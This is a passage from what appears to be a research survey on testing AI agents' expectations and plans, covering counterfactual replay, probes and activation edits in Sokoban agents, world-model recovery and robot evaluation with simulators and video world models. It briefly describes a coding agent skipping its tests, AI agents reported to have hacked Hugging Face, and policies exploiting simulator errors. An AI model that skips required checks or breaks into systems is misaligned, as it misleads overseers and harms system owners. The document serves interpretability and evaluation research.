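Even with recorded noise, the answer depends partly on the sampler. Two samplers can give every token the same probability and still choose different tokens after an edit. Chatzi and colleagues also warn that top-k sampling, which keeps only a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, and top-p sampling can violate counterfactual stability. Once the original and edited runs diverge, the noise for the fiftieth token may apply to a different sentence. The environment's chance events would also have to match. Same-chance replay is therefore best kept for disputes about a particular run. Most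 claims about what an agent expects are better tested with new random numbers, which show how the agent tends to respond to the evidence.

If the counterfactual comes from a learned model of the environment, it also inherits the model's errors. Oberst and Sontag simulated the treatment of 1,000 patients with sepsis and learned a model from records that omitted glucose levels and diabetes. For about 10% of the patients, all of whom had died, the model implied that a new treatment policy would probably have saved them, but the new policy was actually worse than the original. The reason was visible in one of these cases, where the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The counterfactuals helped to find this flaw, but they were not ground truth about the patients.

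### Testing a diagnosis by its effect

Canale and Soulis use counterfactual replay to score explanations of failure. In their benchmark, ReplayRCA, an agent works in the simulated back office of an online shop, where it issues refunds, sends emails and corrects stock records. After a failed run, another model reads the full record, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue on its own.

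The score, called causal repair, is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate in a placebo:

$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{R_1 + \dots + R_k}{k} - \frac{P_1 + \dots + P_k}{k}, \qquad k=5$$

Here $R_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds after the replacement and 0 if it fails, and $P_j$ is the same for the placebo. The placebo repeats the original action because this experiment tests whether replacing that action changes the outcome. An experiment testing why the agent chose an action would need a placebo that lets the agent choose again.

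In one failed run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its final email was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 models tested proposed a better email at step 43, and all five continuations then succeeded. With the original email, only one of five succeeded, so these models scored +80 points. Another model changed a refund at step 42 and scored −60, because none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five in the placebo. With five runs on each side, the standard error of a single score can reach 32 points, so only averages over many failures are informative.

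Canale and Soulis calibrated their test set by replaying 143 candidate runs five times each, from just before the agent's first irreversible action. They kept failures that recovered in at most one of the five replays and successes that succeeded again in at least four. This left 103 runs, including 62 failures, which recovered in 3.5% of replays on average. That figure is probably too low, because a failure with a true recovery rate of 30% would pass the filter about half the time.

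The starting point matters even more. When Canale and Soulis restarted the same 62 failures from random steps, again keeping the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A placebo from one step therefore can't replace a placebo from another.

The best model, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points on average, with a 95% interval from +40 to +63. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. The evidence that one well-chosen action can often rescue a failed run is much stronger, because the scores are large and positive.

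A repair can succeed without targeting the original cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the document or correcting the refund could work. The first repair reveals more about the agent's reasons, because it changes what the agent knows and then lets it decide. Correcting the refund shows only that the amount mattered.

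### Finding the step that decided the outcome

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) compares all the steps of a run. It allows five changes: drawing the agent's action again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool result, editing the history, and switching to another model. Replacing a tool result or editing the history would suit a claim about what the agent expects. Drawing the action again from the unchanged history provides the matching placebo.

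Shah's main analysis redraws one step at a time, keeps all earlier actions fixed, and lets the agent continue. Because the agent also makes all later decisions again, an early step can appear responsible for a later mistake. Suppose that only the third of five decisions matters, and the agent gets it wrong half the time. If a failed run is replayed from step 3, half of the continuations succeed. Half also succeed if it is replayed from step 1, because the agent makes the third decision again. If it is replayed from step 4 or 5, the run still fails. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which is step 3 here. With too few rollouts, this rule could miss a small effect at a late step and select an earlier one.

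Suppose a run fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, each with a probability of 30%. In a failed run, redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2, which lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%. Redrawing only step 2 lowers it to 30%. The two effects, 91 and 70 percentage points, add up to 161, which is more than the total possible reduction of 91.

Shah uses Shapley values to divide the credit between steps. A step's Shapley value is the average effect of holding it at its original action, taken over every order in which the steps could be held. Holding one of the two mistakes first raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, and holding it second raises the rate from 30% to 100%. Each mistake therefore gets the average of 0.21 and 0.70, which is 0.455, and together they account for the full rise of 0.91. In Shah's test of such a case, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and close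 to zero for an irrelevant step.

Shah validated both methods only on small synthetic models with known causes. This is a sensible first check, because real failures have no labeled cause to compare against, but it doesn't show how well the methods work on real agents. The demonstrations use simulated tools and have no replay certificate.

### What a positive result proves

If repairing the history reliably changes how often the agent skips the tests, and the controls rule out chance and length, then the action depends on the evidence of a timeout. This supports the colleague's explanation more strongly than a plausible reading of the transcript does. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models, taken from the philosopher Donald Davidson, between a reason that merely rationalises an action and the reason for which the agent performed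 it. The latter reason must help to cause the action.

But the evidence could affect the action without producing an expectation. The agent may have learned a habit of submitting after a timeout, without predicting what another test run would do. Or the word "timeout" may make submission more likely regardless of the rest of the message. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates an agent's beliefs about its environment, its preferences over outcomes, and the mechanism that turns those beliefs and preferences into an action. Changing the history could affect any of the three.

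Further edits can test whether the agent is responding only to the word "timeout". The investigator could leave the timeout message in place and add a notice that the time limit is now two hours, more than enough for these tests. An agent that expects a timeout should then skip the tests less often, while one that responds only to the word should not. The investigator could also remove the word and state that the tests take three hours and the limit is ten minutes. If skipping follows the meaning of the messages in both cases, the agent is unlikely to be responding to a simple cue. A sufficiently elaborate habit could still produce the same pattern, so these edits don't settle whether the agent represents a future timeout and acts on that representation.

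## Checking plans and world models found in the agent itself

Besides editing an agent's history, investigators can look for an expectation inside the agent or infer it from the agent's choices. Explicit planners are the easiest case, because people can often read their search trees.

### Reading a search tree

In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) checked the predictions of an agent that plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game built on StarCraft 2. Each player defends two bases and decides every 30 seconds which military buildings to buy. The buildings send out troops, which fight on their own. Before each purchase, the agent builds a search tree two rounds deep. A learned model predicts the state of the game after each combination of purchases, and a second network estimates the chance of winning from that state. The states are lists of readable quantities, such as the number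 of troops and the health of each base.

Lam and colleagues adapted CheckList, a method for testing language software. A user writes rules that the predictions should never break, and a program searches the trees for violations. A rule can concern a single state (there are no troops of a type without a building that produces them), a transition (a base never regains health), or a symmetry (swapping the two lanes of the map should swap the predictions). Because the rules come from the game itself, the user can find false predictions without running any rollouts.

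The agent won 80–90% of its games against other agents. In one game it lost, its trees contained 103,520 predicted transitions, and in 26,540 of them the enemy's top base gained more than five points of health. The trees also contained 663 states with a type of troop that no building could have produced. Of these, 611 came from the last decision before the defeat.

The attribution claim "the agent's model predicted that the enemy's base would recover" is very secure here, because the search used these predictions. It is less clear whether the false predictions changed the agent's choice, since most of a search tree concerns moves that nobody makes. Counting violations doesn't settle this, but an investigator could find out by correcting the predicted health and running the search again.

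The rules can also be wrong. Seven graduate students wrote 126 rules after a half-hour tutorial, and Lam and colleagues judged 16 of them invalid. Those rules could have flagged correct predictions as errors.

The method requires states that people can read, so it doesn't work on standard MuZero, which searches over learned representations that nobody can reliably translate into facts about the game. Chung and colleagues could inspect MuZero's predicted boards because they had given it a world model that predicts the visible board.

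### Two standards for a probe

An agent without an explicit planner has no search tree to read, so investigators use probes. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied has 32 activations for each square of the board in each of its three layers. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies a square's 32 activations in one layer by learned weights and adds up the results. The probe's output is the answer with the highest total. Bush and colleagues trained the probe for box pushes described earlier and another for the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Each probe has five possible answers, the four directions and "never", so it has only 160 weights.

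The first way to check a probe is to compare its predictions with what the agent later does. Pushes happen on only a minority of squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of real pushes that the probe finds and the share of its predicted pushes that happen.

The second standard is what happens when the investigator changes the decoded plan. If the agent uses the plan, its behaviour should change to match. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, applied both standards to a network with the same architecture, on difficult levels. To insert a direction into the plan, they made the smallest change to the activations $h$ that raised the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level $\alpha$:

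$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's list of weights for the direction. They also set the scores of the other answers to zero. The causal effect in the table is the percentage of cases in which the agent's action changed accordingly. In the "best case" column, a case is a success if any of the three alternatives worked without getting a box obviously stuck. The last column shows how often at least one of three independent attempts would succeed if each succeeded at the average rate.

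| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average causal effect | Best case | Three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87% |
| Direction of agent from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% | 20% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% | 16% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13% |

The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but editing the activations along its weights rarely changes what the agent does. Only the box-direction probe does well on both prediction and editing. It can also predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

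Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would get a box stuck. But the best-case figures are no higher than three attempts would produce anyway, so they are weak evidence for this explanation.

Interventions also need a control, because a large enough disturbance can change an agent's behavior by itself. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. In the final layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random weights of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. In the first layer, the box edits worked 56.2% of the time and random ones 31.5%, so more than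 half of that success rate might have come from disturbance alone.

The two studies appear to disagree about the agent's own movements. Editing the walking route almost always worked for Bush and colleagues, but changed the action in only 7% of cases in the second study. Bush and colleagues used simple levels and edited several squares over many steps, while the second study used single edits in difficult levels. A later study of the second study's network found another reason for the difference.

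### Reading the plan without a probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that much of the plan can be read without a probe. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation for each square of the board. Some channels directly represent a movement. In one, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right.

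They classified 59 channels as carrying the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step but let the network process the current board as usual, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

Editing the agent-movement channels directly changed the agent's action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe on the best-case measure. The researchers add that these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that their test included both situations. The earlier probe's poor result therefore came partly from the edit and the test, so a low causal effect is weak evidence that an agent doesn't use a plan.

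An edit can also have a high causal effect without showing that the agent looks ahead. The highest scores, about 99%, came from editing channels that represent the agent's next move, which changes the move whether or not the agent looks ahead. To support a claim about what an agent foresees, an experiment must edit a representation of something later than the next action.

The channels also reveal plans that a probe for the next push can't show. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done. A short-term channel then takes over.

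The network forms its plan through small patterns of weights that extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These patterns encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it, so another route can form. Based on this account, the researchers strengthened the patterns by a factor of 1.4, which helped the network, which was trained on 10 × 10 boards, solve a 40 × 40 level. They found similar patterns in four other training runs, though they could not interpret 21 of the channels.

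These studies strongly support claims such as "it plans to push the box left", but offer less support for claims such as "it expects the left route to yield more reward than the right". Bush and colleagues saw decoded plans change in ways that suggested the agent was evaluating them, but the 2024 study looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none.

### Where later behaviour is the wrong standard

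An agent can change its plan. Bush and colleagues let their agent take one step and then added a wall across the route in its decoded plan. Over the next few steps, the decoded plan switched to another route. Comparing the first decoded plan with the agent's later behaviour would make the decoding look wrong, although the agent may have been planning exactly that route at the time.

Making the agent act before it can reconsider helps test whether a decoded plan is correct. In another set of levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a long corridor. Pushing the box straight onto the target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan at first includes this push. When the agent had to act at once, it made the push and failed. When they held it still for five steps, the decoded plan changed and the agent solved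 the level. The early plan therefore correctly predicted what the agent would do if it acted at once, but not what it would do after more computation.

A probe's F1 score can also be low because the agent hasn't finished its plan. The agent in the 2024 study sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, apparently to gain time to plan. The probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of such circles, compared with 68% at matching time steps elsewhere, and then rose faster than usual.

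The opposite problem arises when the probe, not the agent, computes the prediction. Suppose a robot in a row of cells always moves right and its moves never fail. A probe that reads the robot's position from the policy's activations can predict exactly when the robot will reach the goal, even though the policy contains no prediction.

This makes some results hard to interpret. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained an agent to find food in a large simulated landscape. A decoder could predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal memory, which they call a strong indicator of planning. But an agent that remembers a patch of food and walks towards it would also be predictable. Its memory could contain its current position and the patch's location, and the decoder could learn from these where such agents end up.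 A better test would be to change the decoded future position in the agent's memory and check whether the agent goes somewhere else.

A probe on the agent's activations may outperform one that receives only the board even if the activations contain no plan. A small linear probe can't solve Sokoban from the raw board, so the board-only probe does badly. The activations may contain a plan, or they may only make the future easier to compute. Chung and colleagues mention both explanations. They gave a much more powerful predictor the board and the current action of a Sokoban agent of the same type, and adding the agent's hidden activations improved the action predictions only moderately. The intervention results are therefore better evidence of a plan than the F1 scores.

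### Reading the plan or simulating the agent

Chung and colleagues compared two ways to predict an agent's next five actions in Sokoban. One gave a predictor the agent's inner state, such as a search tree or activations. The other ran the agent for five steps in a learned world model and gave the predictor the result. They also predicted whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps.

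Using MuZero's most visited continuation raised the share of cases with all five actions predicted correctly from 40% to 87%. For the two agents without explicit planning, simulation predicted actions even more accurately than inner states did for the explicit planners, because the learned world model was nearly perfect. One of these two agents, trained with an algorithm called IMPALA, shows no planning-like behaviour, so accurate simulation is not evidence that an agent plans.

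The blue square had no effect on the reward. Activations from the agents without explicit planning didn't improve predictions about it, perhaps because the agents ignored the square. Simulation predicted such events well, so an investigator who relied on it might wrongly conclude that an agent foresaw that it would stand on the square.

Chung and colleagues then made the world models inaccurate in three ways. They shrank the model, randomly cancelled 25% of the agent's actions, or displayed the character up to one step from its true position. Action predictions based on the explicit planners' inner states generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. A plan can still show what an agent will try to do when the predicted states are wrong. A simulated agent may see boards unlike any from its training and behave strangely. The results for the blue square were mixed. Each setting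 used only one trained agent of each type, so these comparisons are less certain than the main results.

Whether to attribute a model's error to the agent depends on who is using the model. One of the shrunken models predicted that a box would pass through a wall. If a planner uses that model to choose its moves, the impossible push is part of what the planner expects, and correcting it would misrepresent those expectations. If an investigator uses the model to simulate an agent that has no model of its own, the error is the investigator's.

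### Recovering a world model from choices

Sometimes the investigator can't see inside the agent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices, provided that the agent accepts goals and pursues them competently. The investigator gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways, and the agent's first action shows which way it has chosen.

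Suppose a robot's attempts to leave the first cell fail 30% of the time. We give it this goal: "Either move left first and then fail at most $k$ of your next 20 attempts to leave the first cell, or move right first and then fail more than $k$ of them." Moving right is better when $k=5$, with a 58% chance of success, and moving left is better when $k=6$, with a 61% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from right to left at $k=6$, and dividing 6 by 20 gives the failure rate of 30%. We only need to see its first action for each value of $k$.

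Richens and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the recovered probability $\hat P$:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $P$ is the true probability and $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle competently, meaning that its chance of success on every such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. With $P=0.3$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07. With the same $n$ and $\delta$, the bound for an event with a probability of 1% is 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the condition. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any transition probability, so the method reveals nothing about such agents.

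The guarantee is about the real environment. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that its attempts fail half the time. It will switch at $k=10$, and the method will correctly recover its belief of 50%. But at $k=9$ it will choose an option with a 5% chance of success over one with a 95% chance, which is so far from competent that the bound is too loose to be useful. The theorem therefore guarantees an accurate estimate of an agent's beliefs only when those beliefs are roughly correct, which often isn't true of the expectations that most need checking.

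For such cases, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent is competent according to its own world model. The same method then recovers that model with the same error bound. Because this assumes that the agent has a world model, it can help establish what the agent believes but not whether it has beliefs at all. An investigator can partly test the assumption. If the robot acts on one fixed belief, it should switch only once as $k$ increases, and different goals should give the same failure rate.

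Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average. The errors shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of sub-goals. This suggests that the method can work even when agents fail at some goals, but the experiment didn't test how well the method recovers false beliefs.

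Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. An agent that chooses at random must have a $\delta$ below one half, because otherwise it could pick either first action with equal probability every time, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Under partial observation, the goals must refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the hidden states, and the guarantee no longer holds.

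Richens and colleagues also argue that intervention tests like those on the Sokoban agents may be circular, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to changes in its world model already assumes that it has one. This objection would be serious if the Sokoban researchers had assumed such responses, but they measured them, and most of the probes in the 2024 study had little effect.

### Separating beliefs from goals

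Richens and colleagues tell the agent which goal to pursue. In ordinary use, nobody knows exactly which goal a trained agent is pursuing, and the same behaviour fits many combinations of belief and goal. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the beliefs and the goals from behaviour alone, even in principle.

For example, suppose a robot can open one of two drawers to look for a key, and chooses the drawer with the higher probability multiplied by the value it places on a key found there. All three robots in this table rate the right-hand drawer twice as highly as the left:

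| Probability that the key is on the right | Value of a key on the right, relative to the left |
|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 4 |

Doubling the reward for a key on the left would make all three robots indifferent between the drawers, so we can't tell them apart even by measuring precisely when they switch. The first robot expects to find the key on the right, while the third expects to find it on the left and opens the right-hand drawer anyway.

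Knowing the reward solves this problem only if the agent wants the reward. Levine points out that agents trained by reinforcement learning often don't adopt the reward as their goal, especially in situations unlike their training. The coding agent could be skipping its tests because it expects a timeout, or because it expects them to run normally but places little value on the result.

Evidence from the activations can help, because an investigator may be able to alter a belief and a preference separately. This distinction did not matter in the Sokoban studies, because the game involves no chance. A legal push always works, so planning a push amounts to expecting it. Where actions can fail, an agent might plan a push that it expects to fail, because every alternative is worse.

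### Agents with known beliefs

The best way to validate these methods would be to use them on agents whose beliefs are already known, such as explicit planners. An investigator could build a planner with a world model in which 50% of attempts to leave the first cell fail, although the true rate is 30%. The method of Richens and colleagues should then return 50%. To test a probe, the investigator could hide the planner's search tree and check whether the probe recovers its contents from the network's activations. Damaged world models like those of Chung and colleagues might be used to produce planners with realistic errors.

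Training an agent on misleading experience provides weaker ground truth. If the key was in the left-hand drawer in 80% of training episodes, we know what the agent experienced but not what it learned. It might have learned to open the left-hand drawer without estimating where the key is. The belief maps described earlier reduce this uncertainty for simple agents by tracking what goes into their value estimates.

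A method that fails on agents with known beliefs is unreliable, but one that succeeds on them may still fail on ordinary agents. A built-in world model is in one place and the planner uses it for every decision, whereas a trained network may make several partial and inconsistent predictions and use each only in certain situations.

The Sokoban results extend to some other networks. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study found predictive box-direction probes in a smaller network of the same type (F1 of 72.3) and in a network without memory (F1 of 84.5). Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man. But these are all grid games, and the main network's activations line up with the squares of the board, so investigators know where to look. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents learn to plan in other kinds of environments.

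Language-model agents have no such grid, and their writing is often the most readable evidence. Levine reports that researchers investigating how AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 relied on the agents' written reasoning. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Levine also describes current methods of changing a model's behaviour through its activations as often brittle and unreliable, which weakens the second standard for probes at a time when written evidence is becoming scarcer.

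For the coding agent, an experiment like those on Sokoban would start with a probe that predicts from the activations whether the tests would time out. The investigator would then change the activations so that the probe no longer predicts a timeout, leave the context unchanged, and count how often the agent still skips the tests. As a control, the investigator would make a random change of the same size to the activations.

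## Robots: physical trials, simulators and learned world models

Researchers can probe a robot's network much as they probe a Sokoban agent's, but comparing the robot's predictions with outcomes is harder because they can't restore a physical scene from a saved state. They have to rebuild the scene (for example, by putting a dropped cup back in the gripper), let the robot continue from wherever it ended up, or replace the real environment with a simulator or learned world model.

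### Putting the objects back by hand

In most real-robot tests, a person puts the objects back roughly where they were and the robot tries again. Some laboratories use a reset policy, a second robot program that puts the objects back. Either way, a cup may end up a centimetre to the left or slightly turned. Repeated trials therefore start from a distribution of similar states rather than a single state, and the measured success rate is an average over that distribution.

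This average can hide large differences. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot has to adjust a bottle. One policy always succeeded with the bottle at −60° and always failed at −80°. The researchers were looking for such sharp changes, so the case isn't typical. But if a person placed the bottle near each of these angles half the time, the policy would succeed in about 50% of trials. Against that average, a robot that correctly expected to fail at −80° would seem to be wrong by 50 percentage points, and running more trials wouldn't correct the error.

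Starting positions can also vary less in physical trials than in simulation. When someone returns a cup to a taped mark by hand, its starting positions span only a few centimetres, while simulations often vary them widely on purpose. If the success rates differ, the difference could come from the physics or the starting positions. The investigator can separate the two by measuring the real starting positions from the first camera image of each trial and running the simulator from those.

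Moments in the middle of a task are harder to restore. A person can move the arm back to its recorded joint angles and place the cup in the gripper, but can't reproduce the motion of a cup that was already slipping. Because exact replay is impossible, a counterfactual test has to compare two groups of trials. The investigator should run the changed and placebo trials in random order, so that wear or a change in the light affects both groups equally.

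Real trials also take a lot of human time. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours, or 2.4 minutes each. The table applies that rate to smaller experiments.

| Trials | Standard error at 50% success | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10.2 points | 1 hour |
| 90 | 5.3 points | 3.6 hours |
| 385 | 2.5 points | 15.4 hours |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 100 hours |

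If a robot succeeds in 12 of 24 trials, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 30% to 70%. That result is enough to refute a claim that the robot nearly always succeeds, but not to distinguish a 50% chance of success from a 60% chance.

### Letting the robot carry on

*ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) does not reset the scene between attempts, so each attempt starts from the scene the previous one left. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, writes a task that suits the scene, such as putting the marker in the cup. After the robot's attempt, another model scores the video against a list of yes-or-no questions. Each robot station completed 23 attempts per hour, compared with 14.8 for manual testing, and human work fell from 4 hours to 5 minutes per 100 attempts.

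Without resets, a policy's behaviour affects the states it starts from. A policy that knocks cups into corners will then have to pick cups out of corners. To see how much this can matter, suppose that a success leaves the cup in the middle of the table and a failure leaves it at the edge:

| | Success from the middle | Success from the edge | Result if every trial starts in the middle | Long-run result in continuous play |
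|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70% | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| Policy B | 60% | 50% | 60% | 56% |

In the long run, the share of attempts that start in the middle equals the success rate $p$. For policy A, $p = 0.7p + 0.1(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.25$. Policy A is better if someone resets the scene after every attempt, but policy B is better if nobody does.

Sandhu and colleagues compared five policies on a real robot arm, with 350 continuous-play attempts and about 40 manually reset trials for each:

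| Policy | Success in continuous play | Success in manual trials |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 13.1% | 31.6% |
| π0.5 | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 0.6% | 12.5% |

The two methods used different tasks, so the starting states can't explain the whole gap. Sandhu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between their continuous-play ranking scores and average task progress in the manual trials, but with only five policies, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to almost 1. They acknowledge that each policy's later tasks depend on what it did earlier, and recommend continuous play for screening policies before controlled tests.

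The attempts aren't independent either, because a cup stuck in a corner can spoil several in a row.

If the policy or its critic records a probability of success before each attempt, continuous play is well suited to testing calibration, because the test doesn't require any state to occur twice. But continuous play can't establish the chance of success from one particular state, because the robot is unlikely to return to that state.

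### Simulators and video world models

A physics simulator can return to any of its states, but it only approximates friction, contact and the behaviour of motors. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy trained in a simulator can exploit these errors. In their illustration, the simulator omits a barrier between a robot arm and its target. The policy learns to move straight at the target, which fails in reality.

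They limited this problem by keeping the policy close to actions that an earlier policy, trained on real data, could already produce. Average success on eight real tasks rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative method. A simulator can therefore help improve a policy even if the success rates measured in it are wrong. Those rates are least trustworthy for policies trained in the same simulator without such limits, because training rewards them for exploiting its errors.

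A video world model is a neural network that takes recent camera images and the robot's next actions and generates the images that should follow. It avoids the need to build a simulator by hand, and an investigator can start it from the same real image repeatedly.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, tested a video world model called HF-WM on six policies that had each run on real robots in the same 90 sessions. For each run, HF-WM received the first image and the actions the policy had taken, and GPT-5 judged whether the generated video showed success. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983 and differed from them by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about two sessions out of 90.

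The result is impressive, but the recorded actions may have made the test easier. A robot carries a cup away after grasping it but may try again after missing it, so the actions can contain clues about the outcome. The recorded actions also come from real runs, so this procedure can't replace those runs. To predict a new run, the policy has to choose its actions from the generated images, and mistakes in those images can change the actions it chooses.

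Zhang and colleagues tested seven other world models in this closed loop, with the simulator RoboTwin as the reference. For each task, they correlated predicted and reference success rates across five policies, then averaged the correlations over tasks. The best world model reached 0.60, while a second set of runs in RoboTwin itself reached 0.94. One of the seven, Ctrl-World, scored only 0.17. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fed Ctrl-World recorded actions from RoboTwin and found a correlation of 0.86. This isn't strictly comparable with the 0.17, because it also includes differences in difficulty between tasks. Still, a good result with recorded actions doesn't guarantee one in a closed loop.

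### Why a high correlation is not enough

Correlation measures how closely predicted and true success rates follow a linear relationship, so it ignores constant shifts and changes of scale. If five policies truly succeed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and a world model predicts 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the prediction for the weakest policy is 45 percentage points too high.

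Li and colleagues give a real example of such a shift. They took 240 runs by four policies in RoboTwin, covering three tasks with easy and hard versions, and generated a video of each run from its recorded actions. Human judges, who didn't know which world model or policy they were looking at, decided whether each video showed success. For Ctrl-World, the line that best fits the 24 combinations of task, policy and version is

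$$\text{reported rate} = 0.919 \times \text{true rate} + 0.087$$

| True success rate | Rate according to the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.7% | +8.7 points |
| 10% | 17.9% | +7.9 points |
| 50% | 54.7% | +4.7 points |
| 90% | 91.4% | +1.4 points |

The shift is largest for policies that usually fail, partly because a policy that always fails can only be overestimated. World models also train mostly on successful demonstrations, and may show an object rising with the gripper after a missed grasp.

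Suppose a robot's critic estimates a 10% chance of success, and the true chance is 10%. Checked against this world model, that estimate would appear about 8 points too low, and an estimate of 18% would appear correct.

Subtracting the shift wouldn't solve the problem, because individual combinations were scattered around the line. The average bias was 5.4 points, but the average absolute error was 12.9. Li and colleagues' own world model, DreamTrue, had an average bias of only 0.4 points and an absolute error of 7.1. It still showed success in 12 of the 144 runs that failed and failure in 11 of the 96 that succeeded. These errors almost cancel out in the average, but each would matter to someone asking about that run. The reference was also a simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how closely DreamTrue matches real robots.

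The same problem arises when an investigator uses a general ranking to judge a particular situation. Sandhu and colleagues ranked π0.5 above GR00T N1.7 overall, but GR00T N1.7 did better on four of five tasks that required rotating an object. Before running the trials, they had predicted this reversal from the two policies' results on similar tasks.

### When the judge is also a model

The model that judges the videos can add its own errors. In an audit of 1,454 answers, the ScaleEvals grader agreed with people 90.7% of the time. But it was too lenient, and human graders judged that about a third of the steps it marked as completed were not. If a robot rarely succeeds, even a few such mistakes can make up a large share of its apparent successes.

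In the HF-WM experiment, people judged the real runs and GPT-5 judged the generated ones, so the 2.4-point difference combines the errors of the world model and the judge, which may partly cancel out. Having GPT-5 judge the real videos as well would help separate them.

### Failures of the wrong kind

A world model can predict the right success rate and still be wrong about how a robot fails. Zhang and colleagues had experts label failed runs as planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, or execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The seven world models misestimated the frequencies of these failures by 16 to 34 points on average. Rerunning RoboTwin from the same starts changed the frequencies by only 6 points.

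The world models were even less reliable for identifying the stage at which a robot failed. When a policy had to arrange blocks by size, it failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulator runs and while placing it in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An investigator who relied on DreamDojo would probably reject a correct prediction that the robot would fail at the grasp.

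World models also tend to miss the conditions under which a policy stops working. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 points, then measured the rates again with new runs. The world models understated the difference in 95% of comparisons. For the bottle whose rotation reduced success from 100% to 0%, two world models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement.

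Some of these errors probably occur because the models were trained on too few failures. Tu and colleagues tested how faithfully generated videos followed the robot's commanded actions. All six other world models they tested did worse on failed runs than on successful ones, and one model's error was 60% larger. The failed and successful runs came from different collections, so differences between the scenes may have contributed.

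### Checking a stand-in

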